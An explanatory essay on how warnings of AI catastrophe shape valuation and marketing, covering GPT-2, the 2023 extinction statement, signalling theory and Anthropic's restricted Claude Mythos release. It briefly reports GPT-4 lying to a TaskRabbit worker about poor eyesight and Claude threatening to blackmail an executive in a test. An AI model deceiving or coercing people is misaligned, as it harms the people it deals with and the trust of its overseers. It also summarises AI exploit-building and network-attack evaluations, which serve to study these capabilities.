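# How warnings of AI catastrophe affect company valuation, procurement and product positioning

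## What catastrophic framing is and how AI companies came to use it

Catastrophic framing means describing what an AI system can do mainly in terms of the large-scale harm it could cause. A company uses this framing when it introduces a new model by describing the attacks criminals could carry out with it, or when its chief executive says publicly that the technology might end human civilisation. The best-known users of this framing are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They sell these models to businesses and governments and raise very large sums from investors to build the next ones.

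Any such warning raises three questions: whether it is accurate, why the speaker made it, and how it affects the speaker's business. Answering one does not settle the others. A chief executive can believe in a danger, be right about it, and still win customers by talking about it.

### Framing and lying

In *Framing* (1993, reprinted 2015), the media scholar Robert Entman defined framing as selecting certain aspects of a situation and making them more noticeable, so that the audience adopts a particular view of what the problem is, who caused it, how to judge it or what to do about it.

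Entman's main example is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other offered a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. The certain option was chosen by 72%. When the same choice was described as 400 people dying for certain or a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, only 22% chose the certain option. The outcomes were identical and neither wording was false. A model that finds flaws in software can likewise be described as a tool for repairing it or a weapon for breaking into it, and both descriptions can be correct.

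What a frame leaves out matters as much as what it includes. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, the document reporting the model's tests, abilities and risks at release, described how the model got a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by claiming to have poor eyesight. Transcripts of the test, described in *Quanta Magazine*'s *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), show that the testers had told the model to hire a human, given it a false name and a credit card, and nudged it when it lost track of the task. The card left all of this out. GPT-4 did make up the excuse, so the story was not false, but a reader could easily conclude that the model had thought up the whole scheme.

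On the traditional definition, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to lie is to tell another person something one believes to be false, intending them to believe it. A true statement can therefore be a lie. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. The comrade happens to be there, but the prisoner has still lied. By the same reasoning, an executive who privately thinks that talk of extinction is nonsense, and repeats it to impress investors, is lying even if the danger is real, while one who sincerely overestimates the danger is only mistaken.

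Philosophers call a truthful statement made in order to mislead a "palter". The TaskRabbit story would be a palter only if OpenAI meant to mislead its readers, and the card alone doesn't show whether it did. Threat inflation, which means describing a danger as larger or more certain than the evidence supports, is much easier to check for, because a critic can judge whether a description is accurate without knowing the motive behind it.

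### Which danger, and when

Warnings about AI often group together dangers that have little in common. In misuse, the model follows the instructions of a fraudster, a hacker or someone trying to make a weapon. In loss of control, the system acts outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Economic disruption can happen without misuse or malfunction, when employers buy a product that works as advertised and people lose their jobs. A warning about job losses is therefore very close to a sales claim, unlike a warning about loss of control, which describes a system no customer wants.

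The evidence is stronger for some of these dangers than for others. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report to which developers such as Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent contributed, finds that criminal misuse, false information and risks to critical systems have already caused considerable harm. It describes catastrophic risks, including loss of control, as potentially far-reaching but poorly understood, because researchers do not know enough about what could trigger them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, guided by more than 100 independent experts, finds that early evidence shows no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

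It also matters whether a claim concerns an existing model, which testers can examine if its developer gives them access, or a future one, which nobody can test yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* drew on evidence from before December 2025 and judged that the systems of that time lacked the abilities needed to escape human control, though they were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. That judgement is now a year old. Warnings of extinction have mostly concerned later systems, and some of their authors hedge them heavily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the risks of future AI, that "nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood."

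Hedges like this are easy to lose, partly because "AI" refers to both current products and predicted ones. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, Sasha Luccioni and Travis LaCroix (2026) argue that speakers switch between software now in use and speculative systems that may never exist, often without saying so. A warning about a hypothetical system can then affect what people think of the chatbot on sale. They add that the term "artificial intelligence" began in the 1950s largely as branding, to pitch a summer workshop at Dartmouth College to funders.

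Still, the abilities behind the companies' warnings are real. A World Internet Conference report found that frontier models had improved steadily over the past year at software engineering and other complex work, and that some had matched or beaten human baselines on certain kinds of task. Developers increasingly build these models into agents, which use software tools to plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human help. The report concludes that such gains make some high-risk activities easier to attempt.

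### Who gains from alarm, and who from calm

Developers can gain from alarm about AI because it makes their technology look powerful. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) lists publicity, influence over regulation and investment among the benefits. Developers can also gain from calm, since cautious customers are more willing to buy a product that seems safe and unworried legislators write fewer rules. Existing shareholders profit if alarm convinces others that the technology will be enormously important, or if calm keeps regulators and courts from intervening.

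Alarm about AI can help a company or government department justify a larger security budget or early access to a restricted model, while calm makes it easier to deploy AI without opposition from staff or the public. The press attracts readers with frightening stories and also with stories that debunk them. Campaigners against extreme risks need public concern to win laws and donations. Other critics want less talk of extinction because they think it draws attention away from harms that are already happening. The linguist Emily Bender made this complaint to the BBC, naming environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026).

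The supposed gain in influence over regulation is disputed, because frightening lawmakers may also lead to rules a company does not like. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that executives in for-profit markets commonly push for self-regulation anyway, and that discussion of extreme risks strengthens the argument for regulating AI now.

Much of what developers and investors stand to gain is reflected in a company's valuation, the price investors put on the whole company. If a fund pays $1 billion for 2% of a company, it values the company at $50 billion, although nobody has paid that sum. A young company's valuation rests mostly on what investors expect it to earn years from now, so their beliefs about the power of future models directly affect it. Once a company lists on a stock market, the general public can buy its shares, and the price moves every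 trading day. A company that wants to list in the United States must first file a prospectus, a long disclosure document, with the securities regulator, as Anthropic did in 2026.

### GPT-2 and the first withheld model

OpenAI was still a non-profit with no chatbot to sell when it announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the language model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text, and the model could continue almost any opening with coherent paragraphs. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would not release the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications". It feared that people could use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate the production of abuse, spam and phishing. It released only a version about 8% of the full size.

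This warning was modest by later standards. It concerned misuse of an existing model, and the worst harm it described was fake text produced in bulk. The researchers admitted that they were not sure the decision was right, that others had the skill to reproduce the work, and that GPT-2 made errors such as writing about fires burning under water. But the post also announced record scores on several language tests and ended with an invitation to apply for a job. Two of its seven authors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, went on to lead Anthropic.

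The phrase "too dangerous to release", still associated with GPT-2, comes from coverage such as The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) and does not appear in the post. The decision not to release the full model divided researchers. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended it, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

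OpenAI also changed its plan in May 2019, when it adopted what it called a staged release, publishing increasingly large versions and studying the effects of each. MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of its earlier stance. In August, when OpenAI released a version about half the full size, it said it had spoken with more than five groups that had already replicated GPT-2. By then the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a similar model more than five times as large. OpenAI also cited research at Cornell University in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, though a person had first selected which GPT-2 articles to use.

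OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on 5 November 2019. It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but its partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had adapted GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, showing that extremists could do the same. Readers gave the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, only slightly more than the 6.72 they gave the August version's. The smaller version released in May scored 6.07.

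The columnist Parmy Olson wrote in The Straits Times (*AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, April 2026) that nothing followed the release except more curiosity about what OpenAI was building. That is about right as a summary of the visible harm up to November 2019. The original worry could still have been reasonable, since OpenAI conceded that it could not see every threat and the Middlebury team had shown that misuse was possible. The doubts and caveats in the February post don't read much like a publicity plan, but the model stayed in the news for most of a year even though few people could use it.

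### The extinction statement of 2023

Four years later, the warnings were about extinction. ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous, and in March 2023 Elon Musk and many people in the field signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development. Executives of the major AI companies did not support the letter, but on 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* that they could sign. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

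Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, as did Microsoft's chief technology officer and the heads of two smaller developers, Inflection AI and Stability AI. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that leaders from Meta had not signed. Many signatories had no AI company to promote, including professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. Another signatory, Geoffrey Hinton, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, had left Google that year so that he could speak freely about the risks. Commercial interest therefore cannot explain the whole list. But Hinton's sincerity is not evidence that Altman or the other executives were sincere, so their reasons have to be judged separately.

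Signing the one-sentence May statement committed them to very little. It named no company or product and did not call for a halt, whereas the March letter had called on developers to stop work for six months. The press release attributed the danger to "advanced, future AI systems", which excluded the models then on sale.

The warning drew suspicion the day it was published. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) reported that the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz had called the Center's funding opaque and wondered whether it was linked to executives' calls for regulation. The newspaper added that social media companies such as Facebook had earlier asked for rules and then gained a say as lawmakers wrote them. Its columnist Brian Merchant had argued in March that for someone in Altman's position "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI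 "serves your marketing strategy".

By 2026 the warnings were more closely tied to the companies' products. Olson observed that talk of existential risk had given way to talk of lost jobs and cyberattacks. In January Amodei warned that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In April Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model only to selected companies, saying that its ability to find software flaws made it too dangerous to release more widely. By the autumn the heads of several frontier developers were asking for slower development, while Anthropic prepared to go public.

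## Why a warning about danger can read as a claim of power

When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos was too good at finding software flaws for general release, it was warning of a danger and also describing a skill that any corporate security team would like to have. Anyone who believes the warning, and assumes that a system must be very capable to do great harm, also accepts that the product is very capable.

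A warning that an AI system is dangerous implies that the system is capable only when the harm takes skill to cause. A model that can break into a bank's computers must be good at something difficult. But a restaurant chatbot that gives customers wrong answers about allergies could kill someone, and it becomes more dangerous the worse it works, so a warning about it would not read as an advertisement.

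Even where the assumption holds, an investor cannot conclude from it that a product will be profitable. A model could be excellent at breaking into computers but mediocre at the office work most customers want done. The 2023 statement on extinction offers even weaker support for that conclusion, because readers had to assume, which it did not say, that the executives who signed it would be the ones to build the dangerous systems.

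### What a warning costs the speaker

All of this depends on the listener believing the warning. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it. In the classic model, which *The Confidence Game* (2026) credits to Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982), a sender knows something that a receiver does not. Cheap talk can still be informative when both want the same outcome. A stranger who tells a driver that the bridge ahead is down has no obvious reason to lie. A company raising money on the promise of its next model gains from being believed whether or not the model is any good, so its word alone should count for less.

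The extinction statement committed the executives to very little and no outsider could test it, so it is weak evidence whether or not it is true. Dario Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs committed him to just as little, but he gave it a deadline, so he could still be embarrassed if it proves wrong.

A costly signal is an act that is informative because a speaker without the claimed quality would find it too hard to imitate. The idea comes from Michael Spence's 1973 work on education and hiring. An employer can learn something from a degree, even one that taught nothing useful, if able students find it easier to earn. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026), a paper on companies that exaggerate their AI, restates Spence's condition that a signal cannot be used to distinguish strong senders from weak ones if both can send it equally easily.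 The paper argues that generative AI has made this problem worse, because a company can now produce a sophisticated account of its technology with about the same effort, whatever the technology can do.

A sacrifice made to give a warning can be evidence of one quality and not another. Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google is good evidence that he meant his warnings, but investors can't use it to judge whether a particular company's model is powerful.

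Verifiable disclosure is a statement that an outsider can test. If an AI model finds a previously unknown bug and its developer reports it to the company that makes the software, the company's engineers can check whether the bug exists. They will find it harder to check how much human help the model had. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026), which concerns communication between people and AI systems, ranks verifiable disclosure as more trustworthy than cheap talk. Many real warnings mix the two. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, outsiders could test the small version but had to trust OpenAI's account of what the full version could do.

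### A worked example

Suppose an investor thinks there is a 0.3 probability that a developer's unreleased model is strong. The developer then warns that the model is dangerous. Developers with strong models issue such warnings with probability 0.8. How far the investor's belief should rise depends on *w*, the probability that a developer with a weak model issues the same warning. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

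P(strong, given a warning) = (0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × *w*)

In an example with 100 developers, 30 are strong and 70 are weak. Of the strong developers, 24 warn of danger. Only the number of weak developers who also warn changes.

| Probability that a weak developer warns | Strong developers who warn | Weak developers who warn | Belief after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 24 | 56 | 0.30 |
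| 0.4 | 24 | 28 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 24 | 7 | 0.77 |

A warning should leave the investor's estimate of the probability that a developer is strong at 0.30 if weak developers warn as often as strong ones, but raise it to 0.77 if weak developers rarely warn. Strong developers warn at the same rate in every row, so the value of their warning depends entirely on how easily weak developers can copy it.

Weak developers have a strong incentive to copy the warning. When few of them warn, a weak developer can more than double the investor's estimate of its model with just a blog post and a video. As others notice, more of them warn, and the investor's estimate after a warning falls back towards 0.30. A warning that anyone can issue should therefore lose its commercial value over time.

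That assumes investors notice when weak developers start issuing warnings. An investor who still thinks weak developers seldom warn, after most of them have started, will put the probability at 0.77 when it should be 0.30. Warnings can keep benefiting the developers who issue them for as long as investors are slow to notice who else is issuing them.

### Whether withholding a model proves anything

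A company that refuses to sell its best product gives up revenue, so it seems to be doing more than talking, and people often take this as proof that the model must be extraordinary. But a developer gives up more revenue by withholding a strong product than a weak one, which weakens that inference.

Suppose a year on sale would earn $1 billion for a strong model and $100 million for a weak one, and a reputation for having a strong model is worth $500 million in new investment and sales of other products. Then only the developer of the weak model gains by withholding it. If the reputation is worth $2 billion, both developers gain. There is no value at which only the developer of the strong model gains, because it always gives up more revenue by withholding. Withholding therefore fails Spence's condition, which requires the signal to cost less for the strong sender.

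Real danger could reverse this. A developer whose model could help criminals might expect lawsuits and lost customers after a release. If those would cost it $950 million of the $1 billion, withholding the model costs that developer only $50 million, less than it costs the developer with the harmless weak model. Withholding is then some evidence of danger, but only to the extent that the developer expects to pay for the harm itself.

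The risk of exposure could also make withholding more credible. A developer that bluffs about a weak model must eventually release it or watch rivals catch up, as OpenAI's rivals did with GPT-2 within six months. In the example, a penalty of more than $900 million for being caught would make withholding a workable signal of strength, but only if someone can detect the bluff. In most economic models of reputation, the receiver learns about the sender regardless of what the receiver does. *The Confidence Game* instead studies users who learn how well an AI system performs only by giving it a task. The public cannot give tasks to a withheld model, so a bluff could last as long as the restriction does.

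Withholding a model can also be a smaller sacrifice than it appears. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines how a state with powerful AI could convince rivals that it won't abuse it, models four ways to make a signal costly: paying up front, paying in instalments, accepting a penalty for breaking a promise, and paying a cost that can later be reduced. A developer that withholds a model pays in instalments, through sales lost each month, but it can reduce much of that cost by selling the model later or giving chosen companies access in the meantime, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The signal becomes less convincing as the developer recovers more of the lost revenue.

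Independent testing can distinguish a strong model from a weak one, which withholding the model cannot. A developer loses little by letting outside experts examine a strong model, but a weak one cannot pass. The test is informative only if the testers choose the tasks, get the real model and are free to publish a failure. Without such testing, outsiders have to guess whether a warning reflects what the model can do. In her April column for The Straits Times, Parmy Olson found it hard to judge how far the Mythos warnings amounted to scaremongering "with no insight into the model itself".

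People seem to respond to this kind of evidence. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, gave 374 people in the United Kingdom a story about an invented model called OmegaAI, whose developers said it could help design vaccines. In one version, independent experts tested the claim and were impressed; in the other, they found the model no better than existing ones. Readers of the favourable version rated the model's intelligence at 5.42 out of 7, against 3.60 for the others, and their trust in it at 4.63, against 3.10. They also rated it slightly less dangerous, at 4.07 against 4.39, though the evidence for this difference was weak. A developer whose model passes such a test may not need to warn of danger to make the model seem capable.

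### Admitted faults and forbidden fruit

The explanations so far assume a calculating listener. Psychologists have studied why real audiences might warm to a speaker who brings up the bad news. Olson cites studies going back to the 1940s in which an argument was more persuasive when it acknowledged its own weaknesses, particularly to educated or sceptical audiences. In the best known, Carl Hovland and colleagues tested two talks on American soldiers during the Second World War. Both argued that the war with Japan would be long, but one also mentioned reasons to expect a short war. This two-sided talk worked better on men who had started out disagreeing, while the one-sided talk worked better on men who already agreed.

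Olson thinks Sam Altman understands this well, and notes that he told a US Senate hearing that AI could "go quite wrong". The comparison fits some warnings better than others. A car maker that admits its car is slow concedes a fault that buyers care about, but a developer that admits its model is too powerful is presenting a strength as a fault. Admitting that a model deceives its users or ignores instructions is much closer to the car maker's admission, since customers have to live with that fault.

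Warnings can also attract people directly. In 1996 the psychologists Brad Bushman and Angela Stack tested whether warning labels on violent television programmes put viewers off (the "tainted fruit" theory) or tempted them (the "forbidden fruit" theory). They found that the labels raised interest in the programmes. The experiment measured what people wanted to watch, so the result may not apply to an AI model that the public is not allowed to use. Even if a warning made people want to try the model, they might not believe that it works, let alone pay for it.

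Unflattering descriptions do not always lower expectations of AI, either. In *AI enhances our performance*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) asked people to identify letters that flashed briefly on a screen, supposedly with help from a fictitious AI system that adjusted the pace to their stress levels. The researchers told one group that the system had improved earlier users' performance, and the other that it had made performance worse and was "unreliable" and "risky". Both groups expected to do better with it switched on. The result came from 64 people in a laboratory and held up in an online study with 95 more. It conflicts with *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), in which a system's description did change how well people expected to perform. At most, the newer result suggests that a warning may damage a product's image less than one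 would expect. Telling people that a system will hinder them is also quite different from telling them that it could bring down a power grid.

### Direct tests with frightening stories about AI

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the closest test of whether people infer power from danger. It reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The threatening headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The effect was less certain on a ten-point scale.

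This is modest support. Respondents rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm, so a higher score could mean that they thought AI more powerful or that they thought disaster more likely. The harm was also the one the headlines had described, whereas an investor would want to know whether the same headlines made people think AI better at curing diseases or running a business. The second experiment included a question about the perceived power of AI, but the main article reports results only for capability, likelihood and impact.

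*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) bears more directly on the commercial question. In a side test within a larger study, the researchers gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of seven or eight pages. It combined excerpts from a paper on catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about Hinton's warnings and Anthropic's own account of an experiment in which its model Claude threatened to blackmail an executive. After reading it, participants rated AI's effect on society 0.40 points lower on a five-point scale. Their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points, while it rose slightly among people who read neutral material.

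Reading the packet did not measurably change how people rated AI as a worker. Participants judged whether AI would match human doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years, whether people would prefer it to them, and whether it would replace experts and human company. The combined score did not change, and the data favoured no effect by about seven to one. Results on the separate competence questions were inconclusive. Although the sample was small and the test compared the same people before and after reading, some effect should have appeared if frightening stories strongly suggested useful ability.

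People seem to infer danger from power more readily than the reverse. In another experiment by Myers and Everett, 331 people read predictions about AI in general. Those told that it would surpass human intelligence rated its danger at 5.08 out of 7, compared with 4.05 among those told that it would never match people. The first group also trusted AI more, so claims of great power may help a seller even though they make AI seem more dangerous. The experiment does not show that claims of danger make AI seem more powerful.

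Even when a message makes AI seem more impressive, people may not act on it. Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, showed people short videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Among 470 participants, those who saw the companion video credited the models with more mental capacities, such as having intentions (an average of 2.76 on a seven-point scale, against 2.40 for everyone else). Yet they trusted the models' output less than those who saw the tool video. In a second study with 604 people, the videos made little difference to how often participants accepted a model's answers. After the companion video, people who had worked with those answers rated the models' cognitive abilities lower than people who had only watched the video. If that holds more widely, a reputation based only on description will last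 longest for a model that few people have used.

None of these experiments asked anyone to invest in a company, value its shares or buy its product. Professional investors also have more at stake than paid survey respondents, and more time to check claims. The claim that fear sells AI to investors therefore has to rest mainly on evidence from share prices and funding rounds.

### Criti-hype

Critics as well as sellers can spread claims that a technology is powerful. Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" for criticism that, as *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) puts it, "both needs and feeds on hype". The critic accepts the seller's account of what the technology can do but calls the technology terrible instead of wonderful. This gives the seller free publicity from someone with no apparent reason to flatter the product.

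*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI products that cannot do what their makers claim, discusses US senator Jeff Merkley's objection to emotion-recognition systems. He objected because governments could use them to pick out dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy, which assumes that the systems can read emotions. The paper argues that a ban won on those grounds would back up the manufacturers' claims and speed up sales in fields the ban did not cover, such as hiring, where people can still lose jobs because of a system that does not work.

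The Vice podcast *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, with Vinsel as its guest, applied the idea of criti-hype to warnings of AI catastrophe. Its introduction suggests that people predict a technology could ruin us all "when they're selling something". The term fits a journalist, campaigner or legislator who repeats a developer's warning without asking who has tested the model. It does not strictly apply to the developer, which is the source of the claim.

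Some safety researchers dislike the word. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists it among the labels that these researchers think critics use to dismiss concerns about extreme risks without answering them. The researchers have a point, because the label assumes that the claim of power is exaggerated. It fits the emotion-recognition case because the products did not do what the senator feared. But if a model can find unknown flaws in widely used operating systems, a legislator who warns about it is repeating a fact, even if the developer welcomes the warning.

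## Withholding a model and selling protection from it

Anthropic announced a model of that kind, Claude Mythos Preview, in *Project Glasswing* (2026) on 7 April 2026. It described Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model that could outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic wrote that in a few weeks of use the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company expected others to have similar models before long, and warned that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

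Anthropic gave three examples, all of which had already been fixed. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine remotely. A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In the third example, Mythos combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

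These examples are less alike than they appear in Anthropic's announcement, which omits two qualifications from a technical post published the same day. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) conceded that the FFmpeg flaw was not critical and would be hard to turn into a working attack. They added that Mythos had found Linux flaws that an outsider could trigger over a network, but had failed to exploit any of them after several thousand scans.

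Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's main concern was that Mythos could turn the flaws it found into complete working attacks, known as exploits. When Anthropic gave its previous best model a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, that model produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. Carlini and colleagues also described Anthropic engineers with no security training who asked Mythos for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning.

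Anthropic therefore restricted the model's release. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security company CrowdStrike, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) they fed into the model and $125 per million it produced. That is five times the price of Claude Opus 4.8, the best model Anthropic was selling to the general public by early June.

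On the same web page, Anthropic warned of the danger, listed a price for the protection and reported the highest coding scores of any model yet developed. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than $100 million, since it set the price of the tokens itself. Partners who came to rely on the model would also become paying customers. But a company that fully believed its own warning might have made the same arrangements.

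### What outsiders could check

Outsiders could check very little in April. Software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws, and publishing the rest would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims difficult to verify. They instead published hashes of the unreleased reports. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and it changes if anyone alters the document. Once Anthropic releases a report, anyone can use the hash to confirm that the company already had it in April. The hash can't be used to check whether the flaw is real, so outsiders have to wait for the report to do that.

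The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did not have to wait for access to Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also ran Mythos through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

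AISI's test is the best evidence that the April warning described something real, because AISI chose the tasks and sells no AI model. But the simulated network had no staff defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI would not say whether Mythos could break into a well-defended system. Mythos also failed a second simulation, modelled on industrial equipment.

By May, a newer version of Mythos had completed that simulation in three of ten attempts and the company network in six (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was not far behind. In February, AISI had estimated that the cyber abilities of leading models were doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then both substantially exceeded that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.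 Anthropic had been right that rivals would catch up, and its lead was worth less than the April publicity implied.

### The same flaws with smaller models

Stanislav Fort founded AISLE, which has its own AI system for finding software flaws, so he had a commercial reason to doubt Anthropic's Mythos model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he reports that small, cheap models that anyone can download recovered much of the same analysis when given the code containing the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Fort concludes that the expertise built into the system around a model matters more than the model itself. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* counts his work as one of two independent efforts that weakened Anthropic's claim to exclusivity, though neither disputed how well Mythos performs overall.

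The test was much easier than the task Mythos had performed. A critic in the LessWrong discussion *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* pointed out that the small models received short code extracts with hints, whereas Mythos searched whole programs. A commenter in another thread, *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, noted that the small models recognised the flaw in 18 out of 18 cases but also raised a false alarm in 12 out of 18.

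That second figure would make the model impractical. Suppose a program consists of 1,000 extracts, of which ten contain a flaw. A model with those rates would flag all ten, along with 660 of the 990 sound ones. Only one alarm in 67 would be real, and somebody would still have to sort through all 670 to find the ten.

Fort replied that critics were confusing toy experiments with AISLE's actual record, which he said matched and sometimes surpassed that of Mythos. After Anthropic had finished scanning FreeBSD, an operating system it had used as a showcase, AISLE searched the same code and reported three more flaws, so Mythos evidently misses some flaws that a competitor can find. None of this tested whether small models could build working exploits, and Mythos's ability to do so was Anthropic's main reason for holding it back.

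### From candidate to repair

When a model reports a possible flaw in software, someone has to confirm that it is real, and a real flaw remains dangerous until it is repaired. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of such flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain.

| Stage | Findings up to 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Mythos and other Claude models | 37,966 |
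| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Candidates that those firms judged real | 6,009 |
| Flaws that Anthropic or the firms reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers are known to have patched | 629 |

The firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be real. But they had reviewed only a sixth of the candidates, prioritizing the severe ones, so the rate may not hold for the rest. It also counts flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because nobody can normally reach the faulty code. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, and maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review, in some cases at the maintainers' request.

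The early claims about severity have held up worst. In April, hired reviewers had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), published on 22 May, reports that reviewers had by then examined 1,752 open-source findings that Mythos rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws but only 62.4% to be high or critical. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) compares ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two severity categories, while the maintainers, who know their own software best, put only 51.3% there.

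Patrick Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws. About five months into the project, he found 202 fixed findings and 245 withdrawn ones in Anthropic's public ledger, and wondered how so many withdrawals could fit with the high rate of real flaws Anthropic was reporting. A withdrawal doesn't prove a false alarm, but the ledger also didn't match Anthropic's dashboard, which showed 421 patches at the time. Garrity also cites Daniel Stenberg, whose project curl transfers data for a vast number of programs. Stenberg received five findings from Mythos: three false alarms, one bug that didn't affect security, and one real flaw.

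Some figures that a buyer would want are missing. Anthropic's partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software by May, according to the Anthropic update, but the update does not include the number confirmed. Cloudflare, which helps to run much of the web, reported 2,000 bugs and a false-positive rate that its team considered better than that of human testers, but the update does not give the rate. The dashboard does not separate Mythos from other Claude models, so a buyer cannot tell from it how much the restricted model added.

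In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and objected, with reason, that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it while withholding the details. He also denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. That claim is harder to reconcile with the results at Mozilla, which makes Firefox. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier.

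### Altman's bomb shelter

Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, attacked this arrangement on the *Core Memory* podcast in April. He compared Anthropic to a company that announces it has built a bomb and is about to drop it, then offers its intended victims a shelter for $100 million, but only if it picks them as customers, which he called "incredible marketing".

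Altman said that fear sells the product. He also accused some people of having long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a small group, and said "fear-based marketing" was probably the most effective way to justify that. He granted that part of their case was real and that there would be "legitimate safety concerns".

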